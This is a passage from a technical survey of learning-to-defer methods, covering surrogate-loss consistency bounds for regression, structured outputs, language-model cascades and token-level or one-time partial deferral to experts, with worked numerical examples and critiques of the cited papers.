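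The hinge loss has a much better bound, with no square root and no dependence on $M$ or $C$, so one huge possible error does not loosen it. But a consistency bound does not cover failures of training. The hinge loss still has the trap described in the previous section, and it did worse than ordinary regression on the face photographs.

Several experts bring the same trade-off. For the loss that equals one minus the softmax share, Dang and colleagues list the linear bound $\Gamma(t)=Nt$ for classification with $N$ labels. The joint theorem of Mao and colleagues does not cover this loss, but a direct argument gives a similar bound. Let $q_k$ be the rule's softmax share for option $k$. Apart from terms that neither $h$ nor $r$ affects, the expected surrogate at an input is

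$$\sum_{k=0}^{n_e}q_k\,a_k,$$

the expected cost of picking an option at random with probabilities $q_k$. The option with the highest score has a share of at least $1/(n_e+1)$. Its excess cost is therefore at most $n_e+1$ times the surrogate's excess, with no limit on the size of the losses. With three experts, a surrogate excess of 1/4 guarantees a deferral excess of at most 1, compared with 1/2,400 for the logistic loss. The price is a surrogate that is not convex in the scores and can stop training the regressor on cases that the rule defers.

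### What the minimizability gap hides

All these numbers depend on the gaps being zero. The four patches from the case for joint training are an example where they are not. Suppose each patch stands for an equally common kind, without noise, the regressor is a straight line, deferring costs 20, and the rule can be any function.

The least-squares line has no excess regression loss because it is the best line. But its mean squared error is 67.5, and a regressor that could choose its prediction separately at each patch would have zero error, so the gap is 67.5. Even with a perfect second stage, the two-stage theorem guarantees only that the deferral loss is within 62.5 of the best, which is 67.5 minus the deferral loss's own gap of 5. The true excess is 12.25. Deferring every patch would give an excess of 15, so the guarantee allows a system to do much worse than it would with no regressor.

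If joint training reaches the minimum of its surrogate on this example, the regressor is almost exactly the line through the first three patches, and the deferral loss is about 5, the lowest possible. But the guarantee for joint training is even weaker. The logistic surrogate has a gap of about 35, and with squared errors of up to 10,000, the theorem shows only that the excess is at most about 830.

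The system that performs better therefore has the weaker guarantee. Joint and two-stage training have different target regressors only when the hypothesis classes are small, and in that case the bounds may be too loose to compare the two methods.

### Realizable consistency

Realizable consistency avoids the gap by considering only data on which some system in the class has zero deferral loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, explain that in deferral this property does not imply an $\mathcal H$-consistency bound, nor does the bound imply the property. The extra-class surrogate for classification has the bound but is not realizable consistent. When the expert is right, minimizing that surrogate means raising the softmax probabilities of both the true label and deferral. These cannot both equal one, so the surrogate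 cannot reach zero even though the deferral loss can.

In regression the condition is strict. The regressor must be exactly right on every case it keeps, and on every other case an expert must be exactly right and have no deferral cost. Any noise in the kept cases violates the condition, as does any cost for a case that the system has to defer. Still, the guarantee that relies on this condition is the only one that separates joint from two-stage training.

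Suppose consulting a pathologist is free, and the pathologist reads the fourth patch exactly but is off by 10 points on the other three. Fitting a line through the first three patches and deferring the fourth gives a loss of zero. With one expert, minimizing the joint surrogate finds such a solution if its binary loss is at least the zero-one loss and falls to zero for confident correct decisions. This works because multiplying the ideal rule's scores by a growing constant drives the surrogate to zero, and the deferral loss never exceeds the surrogate. Two-stage training freezes the least-squares line first, and even the best deferral rule for that line leaves an average loss of 36.25.

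This argument fails for the logistic surrogate with several experts. If three options have losses of 0, 5 and 5, the softmax shares that minimize the surrogate are ½, ¼ and ¼, as if the perfect option were right only half the time. The surrogate stays above zero, and minimizing it over a restricted class of rules may select the wrong rule, as can happen in classification with noisy labels. The surrogate $\sum_kq_ka_k$ avoids this problem because it approaches zero as the perfect option's share approaches 1.

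Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) propose surrogates that combine realizable consistency with $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds. They write the costs in a general form $c_j(x,y)$, which suggests that squared errors would fit, but only some of the results extend to regression:

- The joint surrogates need a score for every class label, so they do not apply to a regressor.
- With a frozen predictor and one expert, the realizability theorem does not require costs of 0 or 1. It covers squared errors, and its surrogate is the one-expert surrogate above.
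- With a frozen predictor and several experts, the realizability theorem requires every cost to be 0 or 1 and at most one option to be right on each case. Regression costs do not meet this requirement.

The 2025 bound for several experts has a weaker condition. With $N$ options, counting the predictor, the costs of any $N-1$ of them must always add up to at least $N-2$. This holds if every expert has a fee of at least 1, in the units of the loss. With three experts and all costs at most 100, the logistic version then guarantees an excess of at most 1 when $t$ is about 1/1,200, a requirement half as strict as that of the 2024 regression bound.

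The 2025 bound is less useful when there is only one expert. With the logistic loss, it divides the surrogate excess by the sum of the smallest possible costs. If the regressor and an expert with no consultation cost can both be exactly right, that sum is zero and the bound is infinite. The 2024 regression bound does not divide by this sum.

### Learning from a finite sample

The bounds so far concern expected surrogate losses, but training minimises an average over a sample. Cheng and colleagues fill this gap for joint training with abstention. They assume that the target, the prediction and the cost are at most $M_2$ in absolute value, and that the binary loss is at most $M_1$ and changes at a limited rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess surrogate loss after training on $n$ cases is at most a term for the complexity of the two model classes plus

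$$(4M_2^2+M_2)\,M_1\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The complexity term usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ too. For the hinge loss, the bound on excess deferral loss then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many cases. For the logistic loss, a second square root slows the rate to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many.

For datasets of the usual size, the result has little practical value. The BreastPathQ experiments train on about 1,550 patches with scores from 0 to 1. Even if the binary loss never exceeds 1, the term above is about 0.35 at 95% confidence, while always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest surrogate loss on the sample, which is not guaranteed for a non-convex surrogate.

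Mao's thesis has a section on learning bounds for joint training in classification with deferral to experts whose errors vary, but its regression chapter has no such section. Standard arguments could give a learning bound for regression when the regressor is frozen. If the deferral rule is trained on cases not used to train the regressor, it is an ordinary classifier with bounded weights, and the two-stage theorem converts a learning bound for its surrogate loss into one for the deferral loss.

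### No probability that the expert is right

Some classification surrogates also estimate the probability that the expert is right. In the extra-class construction, if that probability is $a$, the best share for deferring is $a/(1+a)$. A share of 0.41 therefore corresponds to a probability of $0.41/0.59\approx0.7$, the figure for the pathologist in the first example. If the trained share exceeds one half, the conversion gives an impossible probability above 1. In their paper on realizable consistency, Mao and colleagues mention a later surrogate, the asymmetric softmax, that can give valid probabilities.

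When the answer is a continuous number, any expert's probability of being exactly right is close to zero. Counting answers within, say, 5 points of the truth as right can favor the predictor with the higher mean squared error. An expert who is exact 95% of the time and otherwise off by 50 would score 95%, while a model that is always off by 10 would score zero, even though the model has the lower mean squared error.

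The surrogates of Mao and colleagues instead yield the shares $p_k=(T-a_k)/(n_eT)$, which are easy to misread. With three experts, no option's best share can exceed one third, and it equals one third only if the option's expected cost is zero. The shares determine the relative expected costs, since $1-n_ep_k=a_k/T$, but not their absolute size. For example, expected costs of 4, 1 and 6 give the same shares as 400, 100 and 600.

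That is enough to choose an option, but a hospital may also want to know how far off the chosen answer is likely to be. This requires a separate estimate of the conditional risk, which two-stage methods that estimate risk already compute. Unlike a share, this estimate has units. For example, a risk of 64 squared percentage points corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 8 percentage points. The hospital can check the estimates on new patches by comparing them with the observed squared errors.

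## Deferring a whole structured output

When an answer has several parts, a system can defer all of it or only some of the parts. In their paper on multi-task deferral, Montreuil and colleagues argue for deferring the whole answer. In object detection, they see little sense in deferring only the label or only the box, because the expert who takes the case will do both and a mistake in either can spoil the result.

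### One number for each option

Whole deferral needs very little new theory if the predictor is frozen. The two-stage surrogate uses only one cost for each option, so any task loss with an upper limit will do. Three common losses lie between 0 and 1:

- For sentences, the edit distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct sentence. Dividing it by the length of the longer sentence keeps it at or below 1.
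- For boxes, the loss can be one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
- For summaries, the loss can be one minus ROUGE, a score for how much of the wording matches a reference summary.

Suppose a model's eight-word caption for a photograph needs two edits, an expert's eight-word caption needs one, and the fee for deferring is 0.05. If the loss is the number of edits per word, answering costs 2/8 = 0.25 and deferring costs 1/8 + 0.05 = 0.175. Training is then the same as for a regressor with those two costs.

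The consistency proof also carries over. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows more than $10^{89}$ sequences of 20 words, but a system with two experts still chooses among three options, and the bound depends on the number of options, not the number of sequences.

The loss must be an average over cases. Some popular scores are not, including the mean average precision of object detectors, which is calculated by ranking detections from the whole test set together. With such a score, a deferral rule can only minimise a per-image substitute.

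### A label and a number together

Montreuil and colleagues work out the case in which the answer combines a label with a real number. If $e^{\text{cla}}_j$ is 1 when option $j$ gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise, and $e^{\text{reg}}_j$ is its error on the number, the cost is

$$c_j=\lambda^{\text{cla}}e^{\text{cla}}_j+\lambda^{\text{reg}}e^{\text{reg}}_j+\alpha_j,$$

with no fee for the model ($\alpha_0=0$).

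The weights $\lambda$ can determine whether the system should defer. Suppose the model gets the label wrong 20% of the time and has an expected numerical error of 2, while the expert's figures are 10% and 2.5. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.40 for the model and 0.35 plus the fee for the expert, so deferring is better at any fee below 0.05. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the losses are 1.20 for the model and 1.35 plus the fee for the expert, so the system should answer. Changing the units of the numerical output has the same effect as changing its weight.

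The surrogate is the two-stage one with these costs, and its bound improves on the one for regression. The earlier bound depends on the largest possible costs. The new one depends on $A$, the number of experts times the sum of all the options' expected costs. For the logistic loss, an excess surrogate loss of $t$ guarantees an excess deferral loss of at most

$$A\,\Gamma(t/A)\le\sqrt{2At},$$

plus the model's own excess loss and the minimizability gaps. The printed theorem mixes a value of $A$ for one input with losses averaged over all inputs, but the inequality holds if $A$ is averaged too, because $A\,\Gamma(t/A)$ is concave in $A$ and $t$ together. Suppose the three options have average costs of 0.25, 0.175 and 0.40, so $A=1.65$. To guarantee an excess of 0.05 from the deferral rule, $t$ must be at most 0.00076. If each answer's loss can reach 1 and each fee is 0.05, the earlier bound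 requires 0.0002.

Montreuil and colleagues also give a learning bound, but it applies to a rule that minimises the deferral loss itself on the sample, which gradient methods cannot do.

### When two rules pick different experts

The alternative is to train one deferral rule for the label and another for the box. Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a bicycle, and the task is to report the main object. On photographs like this one, the model and two larger detectors have the following success rates.

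| Option | Label right | Box right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Expert A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Expert B | 72% | 60% | 60% |

Expert A gets both the label and the box right when it picks the right object, and both wrong otherwise. Separate rules take the label from B and the box from A. If the two experts' mistakes are independent, the combined answer is fully right only $0.72\times0.70\approx50\%$ of the time, compared with 70% for A alone. In some of the failures, the box is around the bicycle but the label is "dog".

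Yet the separate rules are doing exactly what an additive loss asks of them. The expected number of wrong parts is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58 for the combination and 0.60 for A. This holds in general. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are option $j$'s expected losses on the two parts, then

$$\min_j\,(a_j+b_j)\;\ge\;\min_j a_j+\min_j b_j,$$

so without fees, ideal separate rules can never have a higher expected sum than an ideal joint rule. Whole deferral needs another justification. One is a loss that depends on the parts jointly, as when a detection counts only if both are right. Another is the fee: at 0.05 per expert, the combination costs 0.68 and A costs 0.65. The weighted sum above is additive, so with that cost only the fees, or an expert's refusal to do half a case, can justify deferring the whole answer.

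### Object detection and health records

Montreuil and colleagues test object detection on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with objects from 20 categories. The model and both experts are versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. They need 12, 134 and 280 billion operations per image, and their mean average precisions are 39.5, 43.3 and 52.8, respectively. Each whole image goes to one of the three, and the penalty for deferring to an expert is proportional to the computation it needs. The table's last column averages the three scores, weighted by the shares in that row, which is roughly what random routing would achieve.

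| Fee for larger expert | Model's share | Smaller expert's share | Larger expert's share | Precision | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.3% | 0% | 92.7% | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| 0.15 | 68.1% | 19.7% | 12.2% | 44.2 | 41.9 |
| 0.20 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 40.1 | 39.6 |

The rule beats random routing by 0.5 to 2.7 points, so it finds images on which a larger detector helps. The paper writes each option's cost as its average precision, but minimizing that cost would favor the worst detector. Given the results, the training must have used something like one minus the precision. The paper does not compare the rule with separate rules for labels and boxes.

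The health-record experiment comes closer to one. It uses 5,995 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients, to predict whether a patient will die during the next hospital visit and how long the current stay will last. Montreuil and colleagues sort the cases into six clusters and simulate two experts, each reliable on three clusters for mortality and a different set of three for length of stay. In two clusters, one expert gets mortality right and the other length of stay. The baselines are rules trained on only one task, and there are no fees.

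| Deferral rule | Accuracy on mortality | Error on length of stay | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mortality only | 71.3% | 1.45 | 40% |
| Trained on length of stay only | 50.7% | 1.18 | 62% |
| Trained on both | 70.0% | 1.28 | 34% |

The error on length of stay is the smooth $L_1$ loss, which behaves like a squared error for small mistakes and an absolute error for large ones. If both parts have weight 1, the total loss is 1.74 for the mortality rule, 1.67 for the length-of-stay rule and 1.58 for the joint rule. The joint rule is therefore best if one expert has to take the whole case.

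Montreuil and colleagues also conclude that deferring the two parts independently may be suboptimal. Their experiment doesn't test this, since each baseline routes the whole case using the rule for one task. Applying each rule only to its own part would give 71.3% accuracy and an error of 1.18, for a total of 1.47, which is lower than the joint rule's total. The only disadvantage would be extra consultations. Based on the shares sent to each expert, separate deferral would need between 0.76 and 1.02 consultations per case, compared with 0.34 for the joint rule. With these rules, joint deferral would do better if the cost per consultation were above about 0.27, and worse if it were below about 0.17.

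### The start and end of an answer

*Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) applies deferral to extractive question answering, where the answer is a passage copied from a given text. The model outputs the passage's start and end positions, and the loss counts how many of the two are wrong. Taking the start from one model and the end from another could give an answer that starts at word 40 and ends at word 12, so here too one model should supply both.

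They nevertheless train a separate deferral rule for each position with the two-stage surrogate, add the two rules' scores, and choose the option with the highest total. With the logistic loss they use in their experiments, this choice does not converge to the best single option, although they state that it does. The best score for an option is the logarithm of its cost weight, up to a constant, so adding scores multiplies the weights, whereas the best choice depends on their sum.

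Suppose the model gets the start and the end each wrong 30% of the time, while an expert with no fee gets the start wrong 5% of the time and the end 60%. The expected number of mistakes is 0.60 for the model and 0.65 for the expert, so the model should answer. But the expert's score is higher by $\ln(0.30/0.05)=1.79$ on the start and lower by $\ln(0.60/0.30)=0.69$ on the end. The expert's total score is therefore higher by 1.10, and the system defers. Training a single rule on the summed cost, as in the multi-task paper, avoids this error.

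In the experiments, the model is Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model that could run on a phone. The experts are two versions of ALBERT, which specialises in this kind of question, and the deferral rule has only 4.39 million parameters. On three standard datasets, raising the fees shifted questions towards models with lower fees, and the share of exactly correct answers fell gradually. The system's accuracy was comparable to that of running the larger Llama-3-8B on every question, and it used at most a quarter of the computation per point of accuracy.

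A comparison with three existing routers is harder to interpret. With no fee, all the methods scored 84.2% on SQuADv1, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. With a fee of 0.25, the learned rule had 12.16 points of accuracy per unit of cost, compared with about 3.36 for the routers, which is the figure for deferring every question. When the fee doubled, the learned rule's figure fell to 3.04, a quarter of its earlier value. If cost means the fee times the share of questions deferred, accuracy per deferral halved. It should have risen, because a rule that responds to fees should defer less when the fee goes up.

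### Using the model's own confidence

A rival approach needs no deferral rule of its own. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each. The system can let a small model write the whole answer and defer to a larger one if those probabilities are low. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, compare ways of turning the token probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ into one score:

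$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_i,\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_i,\qquad s_q=\text{the }q\text{-quantile of the }\log p_i.$$

The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer and corresponds to a classifier's confidence in its label. It has a length bias because every extra token lowers it, so the system tends to defer long answers whatever their quality. With the average, the system tends to overcorrect and defer short answers. The quantile with $q=0$ is the log-probability of the least likely token.

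Consider three answers. The first has two tokens with probability 0.6 each. The second has 20 tokens with probability 0.93 each. The third also has 20 tokens. Nineteen of them have probability 0.99 each, and the other, a person's name, has probability 0.2.

| Answer | Sum | Average | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and unsure | −1.02 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| Long and fairly sure | −1.45 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
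| Long with a doubtful name | −1.80 | −0.09 | 0.20 |

If the system ranks answers by the sum, it defers the second answer before the first, even though every token in the second is more certain. If it ranks them by the average, the first answer looks by far the worst, and the doubtful name has little effect. Ranking by the lowest token probability picks out the name.

Output length can sometimes help decide when to defer. When Gupta and colleagues translated French into English with a small model, the longest outputs often contained repeated text, and a larger model could do better. They tested 17 datasets with two sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of language models, and measured quality across all deferral rates. The table gives the percentage change in this measure relative to random deferral for five of the datasets.

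| Dataset | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.8-quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (classification) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| TyDiQA (Swahili questions) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| German to French | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

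No fixed score works on every dataset, and the sum, which is the best choice for Swahili questions, is much worse than chance on TriviaQA. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a small network on the quantiles, the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network predicts whether only the larger model is right. For translation, it predicts the difference between the two models' quality scores. This learned rule was best or tied for best on 10 of the 17 datasets, and its worst result was 0.2% below random deferral. Adding internal signals from both models raised the gain on TriviaQA to 19.6%, but computing them requires running part of the larger model.

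The best method in a study of confidence scores was a learned deferral rule that uses the scores as inputs. There are two reasons to expect this. First, confidence describes only the small model, so it doesn't measure whether the larger one would do better. Second, it measures the wrong risk for most structured losses. If a sentence has ten equally good wordings and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, its answer has a probability of only 0.1 but is sure to be good. One minus the answer's probability equals the conditional risk only when anything but an exact match counts as wrong and the model's probabilities are accurate.

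*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) studies decontextualization, a task with this problem, in which a model rewrites a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone. Simple changes, such as switching to the passive, turn one correct rewrite into many. The method keeps the rewriting model fixed and learns when to reject its output. The paper provides 2,000 hand-labelled examples for evaluation. People judge the rewrite directly instead of comparing it with a reference sentence, so the number of good wordings does not matter. The paper also notes that an earlier consistency guarantee for rejection does not apply to a fixed predictor, because it assumes that the predictor and the rejection rule are both learned.

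*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) later changed the small model instead of the score. It trains the small model for its role in the cascade, using a loss that skips every token both models predict wrongly, and then defers whole answers by their average log-probability. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this raised accuracy by about two percentage points with the same amount of computation. The reduction in computation at a fixed accuracy is less clear, because the paper gives it as 13% in one place and 50% in another.

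Wang and colleagues justify the method with the capacity argument, that a small model's limited capacity shouldn't be used on queries it will defer. But their loss keeps the tokens that only the large model gets right, which are the ones a specialised small model could defer. It drops tokens that neither model can predict, many of which may be noise. The small model often improved even when it answered every query, which fits better with cleaner training data than with specialisation.

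### What joint training would need

Joint training is harder for structured outputs than for numbers. In regression, gradient descent can reduce the predictor's squared error directly. It can't do this with edit distance or ROUGE, which change in jumps as words change, so a second surrogate has to replace them.

That replacement must not distort the comparison with the expert. Language models usually train on the negative log-probability of the correct text, which is 13.9 for a 20-token sentence with probability 0.5 per token. If the expert's cost is one minus ROUGE, plus the fee, it is at most 1 plus the fee, so a rule that compared the two numbers would defer nearly everything.

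The replacement also has to be consistent with the task loss. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) explains that three standard surrogates, the structured perceptron, hinge and conditional random field losses, are generally inconsistent when the system outputs the highest-scoring answer. For example, suppose the correct description of a photograph is "red car" with probability 0.4, "blue van" with probability 0.3 and "blue car" with probability 0.3, and the loss counts wrong words. A conditional random field models the probability of each whole output, so even a perfectly fitted one outputs "red car", the most probable description, with an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The best answer is "blue car", with an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

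The guarantee for frozen predictors covers the whole system only if the predictor's excess task loss goes to zero. A predictor that outputs "red car" never meets that condition, however much data it is trained on. The deferral rule is then consistent for that predictor, without making the whole system consistent.

Least squares offers a way out. Garcia, Essid and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Output Learning with Abstention*, build on a method that Ciliberto, Rosasco and Rudi published in 2016. It applies when the loss of an answer $d$ can be written as an inner product $\langle\psi(y),v(d)\rangle$, where $\psi(y)$ is a list of features of the true output. In the example, the features record which word appears in each position. The method has two steps:

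1. Learn a function $\hat g(x)$ that predicts the features by ordinary least squares. Its target is their conditional mean, here 0.4 for "red", 0.6 for "blue", 0.7 for "car" and 0.3 for "van".
2. Output the answer with the smallest predicted loss $\langle\hat g(x),v(d)\rangle$, which is "blue car".

The regression here needs four numbers rather than one for every possible phrase. However, *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) notes that the constant in the error bound of an earlier consistent method can be exponentially large, and aims for convex surrogates that are both consistent and efficient to minimise. Mao, Mohri and Zhong extended $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds to structured outputs in 2023. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proves a linear bound, so halving the surrogate's excess loss halves the bound on the excess task loss. None of these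 results includes an expert to defer to.

Garcia and colleagues add abstention. Their system can leave out parts of the output at a set cost, and the second step searches over answers with gaps as well as complete ones. With an abstention cost of 0.35 per word, it would leave out the colour, which has an expected error of 0.4, and keep "car", which has 0.3. They prove that the excess loss is at most

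$$2c\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\big\|\hat g(X)-\mathbb E[\psi(Y)\mid X]\big\|^2},$$

where $c$ depends on the loss and the abstention costs. This covers the predictor and the abstention rule together, since both come from the same $\hat g$.

They apply the method to 4,856 sentences from hotel reviews. For each sentence, the system predicts which aspects of the hotel it discusses and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. In "We had great views over the East River", the opinion is clearly positive but the aspect could be the location or something else, so the system may report the opinion and omit the aspect. Abstaining on up to about three aspects per sentence reduced the errors, but abstaining on more made the overall prediction worse. When a second model used the output to predict star ratings on a three-point scale, abstention lowered the mean error from 0.45 to 0.43. Using the true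 sentence labels instead gave 0.38. The second step can take a lot of computation, because finding the best answer with gaps is NP-hard for the loss they use.

No one seems to have proved a corresponding joint result for deferring whole structured outputs to experts. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) proves consistency only for a fixed predictor. But the proof of Garcia and colleagues extends easily to whole deferral. Each expert's cost is added to the list of features, so the regression predicts it too. The second step then compares these predicted costs with the predicted loss of the best answer. If the best answer is "blue car", with a predicted loss of 0.7, and an expert's predicted cost is 0.6, including the fee, the system defers. The same inequality bounds the excess deferral loss, with a different constant.

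The extension gives consistency but lacks the main advantage of joint training, which is that a small predictor can specialise in the cases it keeps. The regression is still fitted to all cases, regardless of which ones the system later defers.

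## Deferring part of a sequence

With whole deferral, if a long answer contains one doubtful name, either the expert writes the entire answer or the system keeps the name. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Sahana Rayan and Ambuj Tewari object that the cost of handing over an output grows with its length, however few of its parts are wrong. One of their examples is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A linguist can tag a few uncertain sentences much faster than a whole paragraph, and the tags already in place give the linguist some context.

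Deferring only some tokens can greatly reduce the use of a large language model. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a router called R2R matches the quality of a 32-billion-parameter model while using it for 5% of tokens. Routing whole queries would send about 40% of them to that model.

Rayan and Tewari keep the predictor frozen and propose two forms of partial deferral. In token-level deferral, the system decides for each token whether to use the predictor or the expert. In one-time deferral, it picks one point in the sequence, and the expert writes everything from there on.

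### One decision per token

At position $j$, the deferral rule $r_j$ takes the input $x$ and the prefix $\hat y_{<j}$, which can contain tokens from both the model and the expert. The system defers if the score $r_j(x,\hat y_{<j})$ is zero or higher, so a positive score now means "defer", unlike in the surrogate of Cheng and colleagues. With $\hat y^h_j$ as the model's next token, the loss at this position is

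$$L_j=l(y,\hat y^h_j)\,\mathbb 1\{r_j<0\}+c_j(x,\hat y_{<j},y)\,\mathbb 1\{r_j\ge 0\},$$

and the loss for a sequence of $L$ tokens is the average $\frac1L\sum_j L_j$. The cost $c_j$ can be a constant, or it can include the expert's error on that token. If the sequence is a series of numbers, such as a forecast for each of the next ten days, $l$ can be the squared error.

For text, $l$ can be 1 when the token differs from the true token at the same position. This is strict, because one extra word shifts every word after it. For summaries, Rayan and Tewari instead count a token as wrong only if it appears nowhere in the reference summary, which is closer to what ROUGE measures.

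Suppose the question is "Where does the Danube rise?" and the correct answer is "In the Black Forest", with each word as one token. Each wrong token adds 1 to the loss, and each consultation adds 0.05. The table gives expected losses for questions like this one.

| Prefix | Model's loss | Expert's error plus fee | Decision | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.05 | 0.07 | keep | In |
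| In | 0.02 | 0.06 | keep | the |
| In the | 0.60 | 0.15 | defer | Black |
| In the Black | 0.01 | 0.06 | keep | Forest |

The average loss is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.01)/4 ≈ 0.06, compared with about 0.09 if the expert writes all four tokens. Deferring the third token also helps the model predict the fourth. Without the expert, the model would have written "Swiss" and then probably "Alps", but after "In the Black" it continues correctly.

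### The token-level surrogate

The surrogate is the one for a frozen regressor and one expert, applied at each position with a convex binary loss $\phi$:

$$L_j^\phi=l(y,\hat y^h_j)\,\phi(r_j)+c_j(x,\hat y_{<j},y)\,\phi(-r_j).$$

Let $A_j$ be the model's expected loss given the input and the prefix, and $B_j$ the expected cost of deferring. With the logistic loss, the best score is $\ln(A_j/B_j)$. The score for the third token is $\ln(0.60/0.15)\approx1.39$, so the system defers. It keeps the model's predictions for the other three tokens because their scores are negative.

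Rayan and Tewari prove a bound on the excess deferral loss by turning the $L$ decisions into one binary classification problem, in which each pair of input and prefix is an example. As in the regression proof, $A_j$ and $B_j$ divided by their sum act as label probabilities, so "defer" has probability 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for the third token. Suppose $\Gamma$ is a concave function that bounds the excess classification error by the excess of $\phi$, the model's loss is at most $\bar l$, and the deferral cost lies between $\underline c>0$ and $\bar C$. If $t$ is the excess surrogate loss, the excess deferral loss is at most

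$$(\bar l+\bar C)\,\Gamma(t/\underline c).$$

Every classification-calibrated loss has such a $\Gamma$, which goes to zero as its argument does, so the surrogate is Bayes-consistent for the frozen predictor. The proof takes each prefix as given, although earlier deferrals partly determine it. This problem is discussed under "Do token-by-token decisions give better sequences?".

The proof requires the positive lower bound $\underline c$ because it divides by $A_j+B_j$, which could otherwise be zero. A fee guarantees this bound, but the assumption excludes a free expert who is sometimes certain to be right. It also excludes the cost that Rayan and Tewari use for summaries, which is zero whenever the expert's token appears in the reference.

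The theorem doesn't need this assumption. At each position the argument gives a bound of the form $a\,\Gamma(s/a)$, where $s$ is the surrogate's excess there and $a=A_j+B_j$. The proof replaces the first $a$ with its largest possible value and the second with its smallest. But for a concave $\Gamma$ with $\Gamma(0)=0$, the whole expression can only grow with $a$, so the largest value can go in both places:

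$$(\bar l+\bar C)\,\Gamma\!\Big(\frac{t}{\bar l+\bar C}\Big).$$

This version is tighter and also allows experts whose fee is zero. If the largest token loss is 1 and the fee is 0.05, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 with the logistic loss requires a $t$ of about 0.000015 under the printed bound and 0.0006 under this one.

Other trained rules for language models have no such guarantee. Co-LLM, the method of *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024), treats the choice of model at each token as a hidden variable. If the system defers with probability $d$, and the small model gives the true token probability $q$ while the large model gives it probability $p$, the token's overall probability is $(1-d)q+dp$. Training raises this probability by adjusting both $d$ and the small model, so Co-LLM is a form of joint training. According to *Token Level Routing Inference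 System for Edge Devices* (2025), this training starts from provisional labels that mark the tokens the large model predicts better.

Co-LLM's training objective contains no fee for deferring. The user sets how often the system defers by choosing a threshold on $d$ after training, and the best threshold can differ between tasks. Some deferrals are wasted because both models would have produced the same token. A deferral loss with a fee penalises those deferrals, since each one adds the fee to the loss without changing the output.

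### Handing over the rest of the sequence

Token-level deferral needs an expert that can supply a single token efficiently. A larger language model can do this, because it continues any prefix one token at a time. Rayan and Tewari give the travelling salesman problem as a case where the expert cannot. The task is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. A neural network proposes a route quickly, while the expert, the optimisation program Gurobi, is slower but finds shorter routes. Gurobi can accept the first part of the network's route as a constraint and complete it, but finding a single city takes about as much computation as finding the whole remainder.

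People fall in between. A translator can supply one missing word but has to read the sentence first, and filling in ten words scattered over a page may take longer than rewriting one paragraph. Deferring a limited stretch in the middle of the output might suit such an expert better. Rayan and Tewari leave that option to future work.

In one-time deferral, $r(x)=j$ means that the model supplies the first $j-1$ tokens and the expert the rest. The expert writes everything if $j=1$, and the model does if $j=L+1$. For a set $J$ of allowed points, the loss is

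$$L_{\text{one}}=\sum_{j\in J}a_j\,\mathbb 1\{r(x)=j\},\qquad a_j=l(y,\hat y_{<j})+\tilde c_j(x,\hat y_{<j},y).$$

The first part of $a_j$ is the loss from the model's tokens, and the second is the cost of the expert's completion, including the fee. This has the same form as the loss for several experts, with each point acting as a separate expert whose answer is the model's beginning followed by the real expert's ending. An ideal rule that can choose any of these points never does worse than an ideal rule for deferring whole sequences, which can choose only the first and the last.

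The cost $a_j$ can also measure the finished output, for instance as the length of the complete route or one minus the ROUGE score of the complete summary. The loss then doesn't have to be split into per-token terms, and $a_j$ already includes the effect of the model's beginning on the expert's ending.

### A surrogate for the handover point

The surrogate of Rayan and Tewari gives each point a score and weights a multiclass loss $\psi$ by how far the point's cost falls below the largest one:

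$$L^\psi=\sum_{j\in J}\big(a_{\max}-a_j\big)\,\psi(g(x),j),\qquad a_{\max}=\max_{j\in J}a_j.$$

In one example, a route visits 50 cities, and deferral is allowed at three points. The cost is the route's length relative to Gurobi's own route, plus a penalty proportional to the number of cities deferred.

| Handover point | Relative length | Fee | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
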